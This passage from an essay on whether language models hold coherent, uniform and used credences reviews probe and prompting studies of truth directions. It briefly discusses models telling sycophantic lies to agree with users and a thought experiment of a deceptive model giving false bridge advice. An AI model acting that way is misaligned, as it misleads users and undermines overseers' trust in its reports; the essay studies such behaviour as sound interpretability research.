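| Rain or cold | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The underlying probabilities are coherent, since 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, but the reports aren't, since 0.34 + 0.26 = 0.60 rather than 0.50. If this is how the models work, the reports distort coherent credences. But Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the pattern also fits a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, and that a respondent who answered 0.5 to every question would produce a similar pattern. So the pattern is only weak evidence of underlying coherent credences.

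All four of those models are now very old, but work from 2026 shows that the problem persists and that its size depends heavily on how researchers measure the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a test of whether a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1. With the same weights and questions, Qwen3.8-27B missed by 0.293 when the researchers read the probability of its first token, and by 0.122 when they asked it to state a number. If the model has a single credence in each claim, at least one of these methods mismeasures it, and more than half of the first figure comes from the choice of method. Jev, a model built to give probabilities for yes-or-no questions and choices, missed by 0.064.

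We can also measure incoherence by treating probabilities as betting prices. Someone who gives *X* 0.66 and not-*X* 0.58 should be willing to pay 66 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if *X* is true, and 58 cents for one worth a dollar if it is false. Anyone who sells them both tickets collects $1.24 and pays out one dollar, for a guaranteed profit of 24 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists if and only if the probabilities are incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses the largest guaranteed profit to score models' stock market forecasts. The models differed more in coherence than in accuracy, which suggests that the two tests measure different things.

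Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.5 to every claim may be perfectly calibrated, but they also assign 0.5 to "it will rain or it won't", where coherence requires 1. Matta and colleagues found that widely used methods of estimating a model's confidence looked well calibrated but systematically violated the conditions for coherent belief.

It also matters whether researchers ask their questions in one conversation or several. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests the coherence of the probabilities a model gives for future political, economic and social events. The checks include whether the probabilities of a complete set of alternatives add up to 1 and whether a broader event is rated at least as probable as a narrower one it includes. The researchers ask in separate conversations to find out whether one coherent set of credences could lie behind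 all the answers. They also ask for all the probabilities in a single chat, which tests only whether the model stays coherent within one context.

Asking about an event and its negation in a single chat is the easier test. A model that has already written "70%" for the event has that number in its context and can subtract to get 30% for the negation. This requires arithmetic and a tendency to be consistent, but no settled opinion about the event. Asking in separate conversations tests whether the model had an opinion before its first answer.

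Whether failing that harder test would count against the assistant depends on what holds its beliefs. If each conversation contains a different believer, then a credence of 0.66 in one and 0.58 in another is a disagreement between two believers who may both be coherent, even though their experience differs only in how a question was worded. If one persona holds the beliefs in every conversation, the same answers would mean that its credences change with the wording of the question.

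Some incoherence also seems to be more than noise. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports a test of the law of total probability, by which an event's probability equals its average probability across the possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. If, to take an invented example, a patient has a 0.3 chance of having an infection, and the chance of fever is 0.8 with the infection and 0.1 without it, the overall chance of fever must be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Across seven of the most capable models, coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent violations were specific to particular questions and unrelated to how long the model reasoned, so longer reasoning is unlikely to fix them. They also tended to indicate factual errors.

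*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures how far models depart from Bayes' rule when they update their probabilities on new evidence. Some ways of presenting the evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to bring out a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often gave better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation from the model's own probabilities. Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the models' probabilities are wrong, so reasoning faithfully from them leads to worse answers.

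In those tasks the models did better by departing from what their stated probabilities implied, which is a problem for the idea that coherence explains success. The models may not be acting on the probabilities they state. If so, whether the assistant's reports are coherent with each other depends on things that have little to do with its performance.

### Whether an idealized author would be more coherent

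If incoherent answers come from speaker weights that change with the question, specifying the author in the prompt should make the answers more coherent. In the earlier example, the two speakers have credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in *X*. If the first speaker has weight *w* for the question about *X* and *v* for the question about not-*X*, the two answers add up to 1 + 0.8(*w* − *v*). The total is 1 if the weights are the same for both questions. They must be the same if the prompt leaves no doubt about who is writing.

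A less decisive prompt still helps. For example, both questions might follow a passage that is *r* times as probable from the first speaker as from the second.

| *r* | Answer about *X* | Answer about not-*X* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) similarly recommends testing coherence by giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions and checking for consistency within that role, since it isn't clear that probabilities should agree across roles. This is a fairer test than comparing answers given in whatever role each question suggests. But using the same role in every prompt doesn't guarantee the same weights on the different people it could describe. A question about the chance of a catastrophic storm may suggest a more alarmist forecaster than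 a question about the chance of a quiet week.

Conditioning also doesn't remove the author's incoherence. Human experts make the errors that Zhu and Griffiths describe, and a model that imitated an expert perfectly would reproduce them. We could stipulate that the idealized author is perfectly coherent, as well as truthful and expert. The candidate would then be coherent by definition, but the model would still have to predict what such an author would say, which is at least as hard as making its own answers coherent.

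Richness raises a separate problem. To get a credence in "cracking your knuckles is harmless and the Treaty of Westphalia dates from 1648", we have to decide whether a rheumatologist or a historian is writing. The rheumatologist may be unsure of the treaty's date, and the historian may believe the myth that cracking your knuckles is harmful. We could ask each expert about their own half, but the credence in a conjunction also depends on how its parts are related. We can multiply the two credences if the claims are unrelated, but for claims that bear on each other, such as whether a drug works and whether a government will approve it, we need someone with a view about both.

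Using an idealized author would fix the failure caused by changing speakers, which may be a large part of the problem with base models. It would not correct the chosen speaker's own errors, and it works best for subjects that a single expert covers.

### Training a probe to be coherent

With probes, researchers have used coherence as a method for finding beliefs as well as a test. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without telling it which sentences are true. It needs only pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The researcher records the model's activations for both sentences and adjusts the activations so that the probe can't simply detect the word "not". The probe turns them into two numbers, *p*⁺ for the sentence and *p*⁻ for its negation, and training minimizes

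(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalizes pairs that don't add up to 1. On its own it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither number is close to 0. Answers of 0.6 and 0.4 have a penalty of 0.16, and answers of 0.99 and 0.01 a penalty of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe's answers towards 0 and 1, whatever the model's actual confidence. At best, the probe shows which sentences the model believes, but not how strongly it believes them.

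Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often over 80%, but the figure was 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model in their study with the same kind of architecture as today's chatbots. Levinstein and Herrmann then tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple factual sentences and their negations. The probes scored well on the method's own measure, with linear probes reaching a penalty of only 0.002 to 0.004, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true" and the researcher can swap the ends if accuracy falls below that.

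The probes had found something that was almost perfectly consistent across negation but had hardly anything to do with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein think this was to be expected, because many properties other than truth are coherent. One is truth in a consistent story with different facts, such as one where the Earth is flat and Paris is in Italy. Exactly one sentence in each pair is true in the story, so a probe that detected truth in the story would get a perfect coherence score. A probe that detected what most Westerners believe would do nearly as well. Testing longer and more varied logical combinations wouldn't rule out the first probe, because everything true in the story is consistent. This is a serious limit on the standard, because better measurements wouldn't remove it.

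### Negation, conjunction and disjunction

Probes trained on labelled sentences have the opposite problem. Azaria and Mitchell trained such probes in 2023 and reported high accuracy, but their datasets contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" and none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a dataset of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. It stayed low even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

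Scores below 50% suggest that some probes were responding to something that negation doesn't reverse. Suppose a probe detects whether two words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do. It gives 0.9 to both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France", so its credences in the claim and its negation add up to 1.8. This probe is right about every affirmative sentence and wrong about every negated one, so an accuracy test on affirmative sentences alone would not reveal the problem.

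Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes are good enough, and that earlier ones failed because the models didn't represent truth consistently. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences and tested them on the negated versions, for eight Llama models and six topics. The probes failed on all six topics for both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics for the 13B models and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for that model's instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, the kind of probe made little difference.

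If they are right, the failure is stronger evidence against LLaMA 30B having coherent beliefs than against the probes, since there was nothing coherent to find. The improvement with more capable models supports this explanation, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold. AUROC also compares negated sentences only with each other. A probe could rank them perfectly while scoring each one higher than its affirmative version, and its outputs would still be inconsistent.

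The same worry applies to their test of richness. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also succeeded on statements joined by "and" or "or", although they did noticeably worse with "or" on three topics. These probes might be ignoring the connecting word and averaging how true the two parts are.

| Parts | Averaging probe | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | true | true |
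| One true | 0.5 | false | true |
| Both false | 0 | false | false |

This probe ranks every true conjunction above every false one, and every true disjunction above every false one, so it would have an AUROC of 1 on both tests. Yet it always gives "A and B" and "A or B" the same number, which shows that it doesn't capture the meaning of either. A better test would compare the probe's numbers for the two sentences directly, because a coherent believer who thinks that exactly one of the parts is true must give "A or B" a high probability and "A and B" a low one.

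### How far probes are from coherence

Dies and colleagues measured the distance directly in September 2026, as part of their work on belief stability. For each pair of statements *P* and *x*, their probes gave probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither" to *P*, to *x* and to "Given *x*, *P*", nine in all. In the logic they use, "Given *x*, *P*" is neither true nor false when *x* is false, and otherwise has the same status as *P*. Its probability of truth should therefore never exceed that of *P*, and three similar constraints also apply.

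Across 12 chat models and three subjects, at most 0.21% of the pairs for any model and subject met all four constraints exactly, but most came close. Dies and colleagues calculated the root-mean-square change needed to make the nine numbers coherent. For the typical model, the median change was 0.015 for the locations of cities, 0.052 for medical indications and 0.062 for the meanings of words. For comparison, answers of 0.66 and 0.58 would each have to fall by 0.12 to add up to 1.

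The figures are encouraging, but some of the coherence may come from how the probes were trained. Dies and colleagues labelled the conditional statements by the same logic they later used to test coherence. A probe that matched every label exactly would be perfectly coherent, so a fairly accurate probe will be fairly coherent whether or not the model connects the statements. That could also explain why the probes did best on cities, where the facts are clearest. A simpler probe, which isn't designed to give calibrated probabilities, was less coherent.

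*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes a small network that extracts the probabilities of an event and its complement from a model's internal vectors. These probabilities were more coherent than the ones the same models stated, but this is partly because the training procedure enforces the rule that the two add up to 1.

Probabilities can also be coherent for every pair of statements but incoherent as a whole. Suppose a probe assigns probability 0.5 to each of three people being in London, and probability 1 to exactly one of any two being there. These probabilities are coherent for any two of the people but not for all three, because two of the three must be either both in London or both elsewhere. A test that checks statements two at a time would not detect the conflict.

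## The uniformity standard applied to the four candidates

The uniformity standard requires one method of decoding to work whatever the subject. A probe could give coherent results for every sentence about cities, including negations and conjunctions, and still fail this standard because it is useless for sentences about numbers. Coherence concerns logically connected sentences, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", while uniformity also covers unrelated sentences, such as "Paris is in France" and "seven is larger than two".

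Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall between two extremes. A perfectly uniform model would represent truth for every sentence along a single direction at a single layer, while a completely non-uniform one would have no consistent direction even within a very narrow subject. They count methods strictly, so reading a model would take two methods if true sentences lay at one end of a direction for cities and at the opposite end for numbers.

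If a probe has worked on cities, numbers and Spanish vocabulary without retraining, we have some reason to trust it on claims we can't check, such as those about job candidates.

### A standard that depends on the available tools

Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it is meant to make a representation useful to the people studying a model. Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends on researchers' techniques. For example, probes work better at later layers when sentences are logically more complex, perhaps because the model evaluates *A* and *B* separately before it evaluates "*A* and *B*". To a researcher who always probes the same layer, this looks like a lack of uniformity. But if researchers had a rule for choosing the layer for each sentence that worked in every subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would count the representation as highly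 uniform. They hope for similar progress from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret.

This flexibility needs a limit, because we could describe any collection of probes as one method ("for cities use the first probe, for numbers use the second"). Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for the standard suggests one. They object to representations when we can't predict where to find them for a new sentence, so the rule for choosing a probe has to work on subjects without labelled sentences. A rule that chooses the layer by counting the "and"s in a sentence could do this, but a list of probes, each fitted to one subject, doesn't tell us which probe to use for a new subject.

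### Scattered beliefs

One could object that a model might have beliefs that no single method can read. Suppose a model stores its verdicts about cities and its verdicts about numbers in different parts of the network, using unrelated codes, and relies on all of them when it plans trips and budgets. It would be accurate, coherent and guided by what it stores. We wouldn't stop attributing beliefs to people if their brains turned out to store recipes and politics in different codes.

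Herrmann and Levinstein concede most of this. They accept that a model tracking the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but deny that it would have a single belief-like representation. They defend the standard by appealing to their practical aims, so their reply doesn't show that such a model lacks the belief that Paris is in France.

There is also a reason to expect some uniformity, apart from its convenience to us. To judge "Paris is in France and seven is larger than two", a model has to combine a judgment about geography with one about arithmetic. If both are in the same code, one mechanism for "and" is enough. With 1,000 subjects in 1,000 unrelated codes, the model would need to handle about 500,000 pairs of codes, or translate them all into a common code, which researchers could then look for with a probe. So a model that reasons well across subjects seems unlikely to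 use an unrelated code for each one, although the common code might appear only late in the computation.

### Directions that flip

The early evidence was mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that, in the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on sentences about what Spanish words mean. The two kinds of sentence seem to have nothing in common except being true or false. But in the 13B model, the direction that separated true from false sentences of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" was opposite to the one for "*x* is smaller than *y*". In the 70B model, both forms separated along a common direction.

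*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with a decoder that is given only the words of a sentence, not the model's activations. When this decoder is trained on "larger" sentences and tested on "smaller" ones, it gets every answer wrong, presumably because the pairs of numbers that make one sentence true make the other false. Marks and Tegmark's simple probe was right 7% of the time for the 13B model and 55% for the 70B model. The larger model's score is close to what guessing would give, but well above the near-zero score that relying on the wording would give, so its activations seem to contain something that partly corrects for the wording.

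Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe can pick up truth together with another feature, such as how closely two words are associated. The true affirmative sentence "Paris is in France" pairs associated words, while the true negated sentence "Paris is not in Japan" pairs unassociated ones. Suppose truth has strength *T* in the activations and association has strength *A*. True affirmative sentences then lie at (*T*, *A*), true negated ones at (*T*, −*A*), and false sentences at the opposite points. A probe that subtracts the average false activation from the average true one, using only affirmative sentences, points along (*T*, *A*). It gives true affirmative sentences a score of *T*² + *A*² and true negated ones *T*² − *A*².

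| *T* | *A* | Score, true affirmative | Score, true negated | Result on negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | every verdict reversed |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | no better than chance |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 | correct |

If the researcher trains the probe on both kinds of sentence, association cancels out and the probe's direction tracks only truth. That would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes generalized better after training on statements together with their opposites. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes a similar two-dimensional structure in models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. One direction points from false to true for all statements, and the other reverses for negated ones.

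### Probing every layer

Those studies mostly drew their conclusions from one chosen layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate linear probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama family and two from Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used six factual tasks and three arithmetic ones:

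| Tasks | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|
| One fact | whether a city is in a country |
| Negation | whether a city is *not* in a country |
| Conjunction | whether two such facts both hold |
| Counting (three tasks) | whether exactly so many of 2, 5 or 6 listed cities are in a country (the longest list asks about two countries) |
| Arithmetic (three tasks) | whether an equation with 1, 2 or 3 operations is correct |

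Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were almost perfect on other such facts from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated facts, so they ranked nearly every false negation above every true one. By the middle layers, they classified both kinds well.

The reason seems to be the same as in the invented example. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with negation accounted for about 38% of the variation connected with truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Poulis and colleagues note that Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12. They conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the computation, not a universal property of truth directions.

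This is fairly good evidence for uniformity. A researcher who probed only layer 7 would think the model had no common code for affirmative and negated facts, but the model has one a few layers later.

### Counting and arithmetic

Some probes transferred strikingly well between subjects. At layer 25, a probe trained only on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks.

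Probes transferred poorly when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, close to chance. Two-city lists don't really require counting, because the model can check whether both cities are in the country. Performance dropped once lists had three cities and changed little with longer lists. In arithmetic, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

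A failure like this could mean that the model represents the answer in a different way, or that it hasn't computed an answer at all. Only the first counts against uniformity. For the five-city lists, a probe trained on that task reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about the answer that the two-city probe missed. For equations with three operations, the activations for correct and incorrect equations were so mixed together that there may have been little for a probe to find. A probe isn't at fault for failing to detect whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 is correct if the model hasn't computed that.

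Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' answers, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. They also acknowledge that the harder statements are longer, and that larger models or models trained to reason might do better.

### The effect of instructions

The truth direction also depends on what the prompt asks the model to do. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For the simplest factual tasks, the truth directions for the two formats were almost at right angles. When the prompts all asked the model to assess a statement but worded the instruction differently, the directions were close to each other.

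Instructions often improved transfer. The probe trained on one-operation equations went from 0.96 to 1.0 on the simple city tasks, and a probe trained on two operations, which had transferred weakly before, reached 0.96. A nonsense phrase of the same length moved the direction less than the instruction did and didn't bring the same improvement. When the researchers kept the instruction but left out "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. One explanation is that a probe applied at "Answer:" detects the verdict the model is about to give, whereas a probe applied at the end of a bare statement detects something the model computes while reading.

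If so, researchers can make their readings more uniform by asking the model for a verdict on every sentence. This works in an experiment but is less useful for an agent halfway through writing a program. Nobody is asking the agent whether each line it reads is correct, and the probe that works best after a question may not work without one.

### General and specific directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specific truth directions exist in the same model. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But probes trained on these statements did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.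 A probe trained on all the data together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of it.

To separate general directions from specific ones, they trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first general direction was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that worked well in one domain and were close to chance in the others. In further tests, they found directions that worked in some groups of domains but not in others.

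The general direction is weaker evidence of uniformity than it seems. Suppose a model marks truth about cities along one axis and truth about numbers along a second, unrelated axis. A probe pointing diagonally between the two would separate true from false in both subjects, but it would be useless for a third subject with its own axis. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. A better test is to train a probe on many subjects and then try it on one left out of the training. Ying and colleagues cite 2024 work by Junteng Liu and others, in which a probe trained on more than 40 datasets generalized robustly to new tasks, while probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy.

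They also found that the similarity of two probes' directions, adjusted for how much the activations vary along each dimension, almost perfectly predicts how well one probe will work in the other's domain (*R*² = 0.98). But we can't use this to predict whether a probe will work in a new domain until we have labelled sentences from that domain to train the second probe.

Another difficulty is that a probe may be uniform across the five kinds of truth because it detects something broader than truth, such as whether a sentence is acceptable. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true in the fictional set, and "I told the jury the correct information" counts as true in the ethical set because it describes good conduct. Someone can accept the first as shorthand for a claim about a novel, but the second is true only if the speaker gave the jury correct information. A direction that groups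 both with true statements about the boiling point of water may be too general to represent belief.

Ying and colleagues also compared the two sorts of direction by steering Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which correspond to a rise of about 5% and a fall of about 7% in the ratio itself. These effects are small, and the test favours the specific directions, many of which came from similar factual datasets. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse. The result is a weak reason to doubt that the most widely applicable direction is the one the model uses.

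### Familiar wording and ordinary topics

Bao and colleagues found more favourable evidence for everyday use. They trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, about 55% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, so it accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. On MMLU's exam questions, these probes generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. The probe therefore carried over to new subjects and a new format, but not well enough to rely on its classification of a single answer.

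In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes detect truth when the wording is less familiar. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score suggests that truth had become harder to find in the activations, not just that an old probe had failed to transfer.

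True and false statements with ordinary wording were easy to separate in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (AUROC of at least 0.96 on the simplest set). Separation generally got worse as the sentences became less probable as text. This decline was steeper when the researchers asked the model to choose between "true" and "false" than when they used a probe. Negation made almost no difference once the probe had trained on negated sentences. The largest model they tested, with 70 billion parameters, was the least robust when they used a non-linear probe.

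Stability under rewording is part of coherence, but rewording did more damage in some subjects than in others. The non-linear probe held up well on sociology and marketing, while its performance on world history started high and fell sharply. A probe can therefore perform equally well on two subjects in a clean test but differently on the messages people actually type. Haller and colleagues found that familiarity didn't explain the difference, since some subjects with less probable sentences were more robust. Longer sentences may be part of the reason, and machine translation can introduce its own errors.

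### One question for every subject

Even if we ask the assistant the same question about every subject, its answer may relate to its belief differently in each one. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.9 in a claim about rivers and in a claim about a drug, but post-training has made it cautious about medicine, so it states 90% for the first and 60% for the second. We would need one conversion for rivers and another for drugs to recover its credence. For politics, there might be no conversion that works, because an assistant trained to be neutral could say 50% about every disputed policy, whatever its credence.

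Researchers could test this by working out how stated probabilities relate to decisions in one subject and checking whether the same relation predicts decisions in another. Until they do, we shouldn't assume a question that works for geography also works for medicine. That assumption is riskiest on contested topics, where we most need a uniform method because we can't check the answers.

The raw mixture has a similar problem with a different cause. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" probably appears mostly in quizzes, whose writers know the answer, while "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" appears in forums full of people who don't. The same yes-or-no format therefore gives roughly the truth about capitals and roughly popular opinion about joints.

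The probability of a whole sentence does even worse on uniformity, because its correlation with truth changes sign when the sentences are negated. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's rule about flipped directions, affirmative and negated sentences would need two different methods.

A researcher could make the yes-or-no format more reliable by starting every prompt with several correctly answered quiz questions, but that would replace the raw mixture with an approximation of the idealized author.

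### No author is ideal everywhere

The best author to condition on depends on the subject. Suppose three authors answer questions with these accuracies, which are invented:

| Author | Joints | Treaties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatologist | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Historian | 55% | 95% | 75% |
| Encyclopedia editor | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The encyclopedia editor is the best single prompt for all subjects, but its answers in each subject are less accurate than the specialist's. Switching between the specialists raises accuracy to 95%, but then we are using a different prompt for each subject, like the list of probes fitted one by one.

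A single instruction might give us both advantages, such as "The following was written by a leading expert on the subject of the question". The author would change with the subject but the method would stay the same, much as a rule for choosing layers can be one method. This would probably work for questions about joints and treaties. But many leading experts on homeopathy are homeopaths, and those who know most about horoscopes are often astrologers. Conditioning on them could produce a confident, well-read author who is wrong about the subject.

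We could try to fix this by asking for an expert from a field with reliable methods, such as a pharmacologist for homeopathy, but we choose the pharmacologist because we already have a view about whether homeopathy works. In a new subject where two fields disagree, as economists and sociologists might about the causes of crime, we would have to decide which field to trust before the method could give an answer. We could leave that decision to the model by asking for "whichever expert is most likely to be right". The prompt would then be the same for every subject, but the answer would depend on the model's opinion about who is right rather than any particular author's.

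## The use standard applied to the four candidates

The use standard excludes credences that make no difference to what the model does, even if they are accurate and coherent on every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein require the model to tend to rely on the identified state, "in a role appropriate for belief", when it determines its output.

### Readable information and information the model relies on

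A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use them to track its age. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a philosophical tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information. On that view, a successful probe is already good evidence of representation. The paper's example is a set of probes that recovered the state of a game board from a model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

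The use standard also requires that the model use what the probe reads. Suppose a model stores two numbers, *u* and *v*, which are both 1 for every true sentence and −1 for every false one, and its log odds of answering "TRUE" are 3*u*. A probe that reads *v* is never wrong. But changing *v* from 1 to −1 has no effect on the answer, whereas making the same change to *u* lowers the probability of "TRUE" from 0.95 to 0.05. Testing the probe on more sentences can't reveal this difference, because *u* and *v* always agree, so the researcher has to change one and leave the other alone.

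The state must also affect the output in the way a belief would. This kind of requirement is easy to check for grammar. After "People", a model should predict "are", and if a researcher changes its internal marking from plural to singular, it should predict "is". Herrmann and Levinstein point out that belief is harder to test because a model could use a belief in many ways, and nobody has a good overall account of how any large model produces its output.

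### Truthful and deceptive models

In the paper's example, a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs. Suppose two such models advise walkers about a bridge that is open.

| Model's belief | Truthful model's advice | Deceptive model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is open (true) | "It's open" | "It's closed" |
| The bridge is closed (false) | "It's closed" | "It's open" |

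Each model achieves its aim only when its belief is true. The deceptive model tells the truth by accident when its belief is false. Changing a state inside the deceptive model from "open" to "closed" makes its advice correct. A researcher who assumed the model was truthful would conclude that the change had improved its belief.

We can reduce the problem by stating the goal in the prompt. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a user is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose a researcher pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model relies on those activations, it should now recommend the newspaper. In another, the user wants the cheaper of two record players, which cost $50 and $75. After the same change to "75 is bigger than 50", the model should recommend the $75 one "because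 it is cheaper".

These thought experiments describe a good test. Someone with the false belief would sensibly give the changed answer, whereas general damage to the network might just as easily make the model recommend the apple.

### The mixture as a description of the output

The raw mixture has the weakest case for meeting the standard. Its 0.695 for the knuckle claim *is* the model's probability of affirming the claim, so it can't explain why the model affirms it that often. Similarly, saying that half of a coin's tosses are heads doesn't explain why it lands heads half the time.

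One could reply that the output does guide the model, because the software adds each chosen word to the text and the model reads it before predicting the next one. But the model reads the word, not its probability. If the software replaced "Yes" with "No", the model would have to continue from "No", and the 0.695 would have no further effect. (The activations that produced the number might, but they are internal states.)

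The best reply is that the mixture describes something inside the model. Perhaps the model represents how likely each speaker is to be writing and what each would say, and combines the two. We could test this by finding the speakers' weights in the activations and changing them. In the knuckle example, raising the specialist's weight from 0.1 to 0.6, and reducing the other two in proportion, should lower the chance of affirming the claim from 0.695 to 0.34. This change should also make the text sound more like a specialist's and alter its claims about other joint problems.

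If that worked, the weights would meet the use standard, but as beliefs about who is writing. The model would rely on a credence of 0.6 that the writer is a specialist. It needn't have any credence about knuckles, and the average of the speakers' opinions might not exist anywhere in the network until the final layer.

A larger system could also use the mixture's number. For example, a website might display a health warning whenever a base model's probability of "yes" exceeds 0.5. The number would then guide the website's behavior, which makes it a candidate for the website's belief rather than the model's.

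### An author who is usually absent

The objection to the idealized author is that it guides the output only when the prompt calls for it. With no textbook in the prompt, the specialist contributes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the mixture's 0.695. A person who believes that knuckle-cracking is harmless relies on that belief whenever it is relevant, for example when deciding whether to tell a child to stop. The idealized author's opinion could be just as relevant to a forum post about joints but have almost no influence on the text.

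People's beliefs are usually dormant too, which could be a defense of the author as a candidate. Someone can believe for years that the Treaty of Westphalia dates from 1648 without thinking about it. But a relevant problem is enough to activate a person's dormant belief, whereas activating the author's takes a prompt that suggests an expert is writing. A developer could start every conversation with such a prompt, but the result would be much like an assistant persona.

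A better reply is that the model may rely on what the expert knows even when someone else is speaking, just as a novelist has to keep track of the truth to write a convincing liar. If so, altering the information behind the expert's answer should also change what the model's liars say. Tests on role-playing models bear on this prediction. But if it is correct, many characters share the information that guides the output. The expert is only one way to get that information out, so the reply supports locating the model's beliefs in an internal state more than in the author.

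### Changing the verdict inside a model

A researcher can intervene on an internal state to test directly whether the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark did this in 2023 with LLaMA-2 models, which are now very old, but their procedure is still a clear example of how an intervention works.

They first had to find where in the network to intervene. They gave the model two statements about cities, each labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for its label. They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, ran the model on this version and saved the activations. Next, they ran the Chicago version, replacing the activation at one position and layer with the saved one, and measured how far the model's prediction moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every position and layer.

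In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of activations affected the model's answer. The first was over the name of the city and probably represented which city it was. The last was at the end of the prompt and already encoded the answer. The middle group was over the end of the statement, where the model could combine information from the whole sentence, so Marks and Tegmark suspected that it stored the statement's truth value.

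To find a direction to push in, they trained probes on this middle group using one kind of statement, such as those about cities. They scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement would make the probe score the result like the average true one. Then, while the model processed sentences about the meanings of Spanish words, they added the direction to the middle group if the sentence was false and subtracted it if the sentence was true.

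To score the result, let *D* be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over a set of sentences. For false sentences, the effect of the intervention is

(*D* for altered false sentences − *D* for false sentences) / (*D* for true sentences − *D* for false sentences).

For example, if *D* is normally 0.8 for true sentences and −0.6 for false ones, and the intervention raises the value for false sentences to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4 = 0.79. An effect of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false sentences "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. The formula for making the model label true sentences as false is the same with the roles reversed.

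| Training sentences | Type of probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
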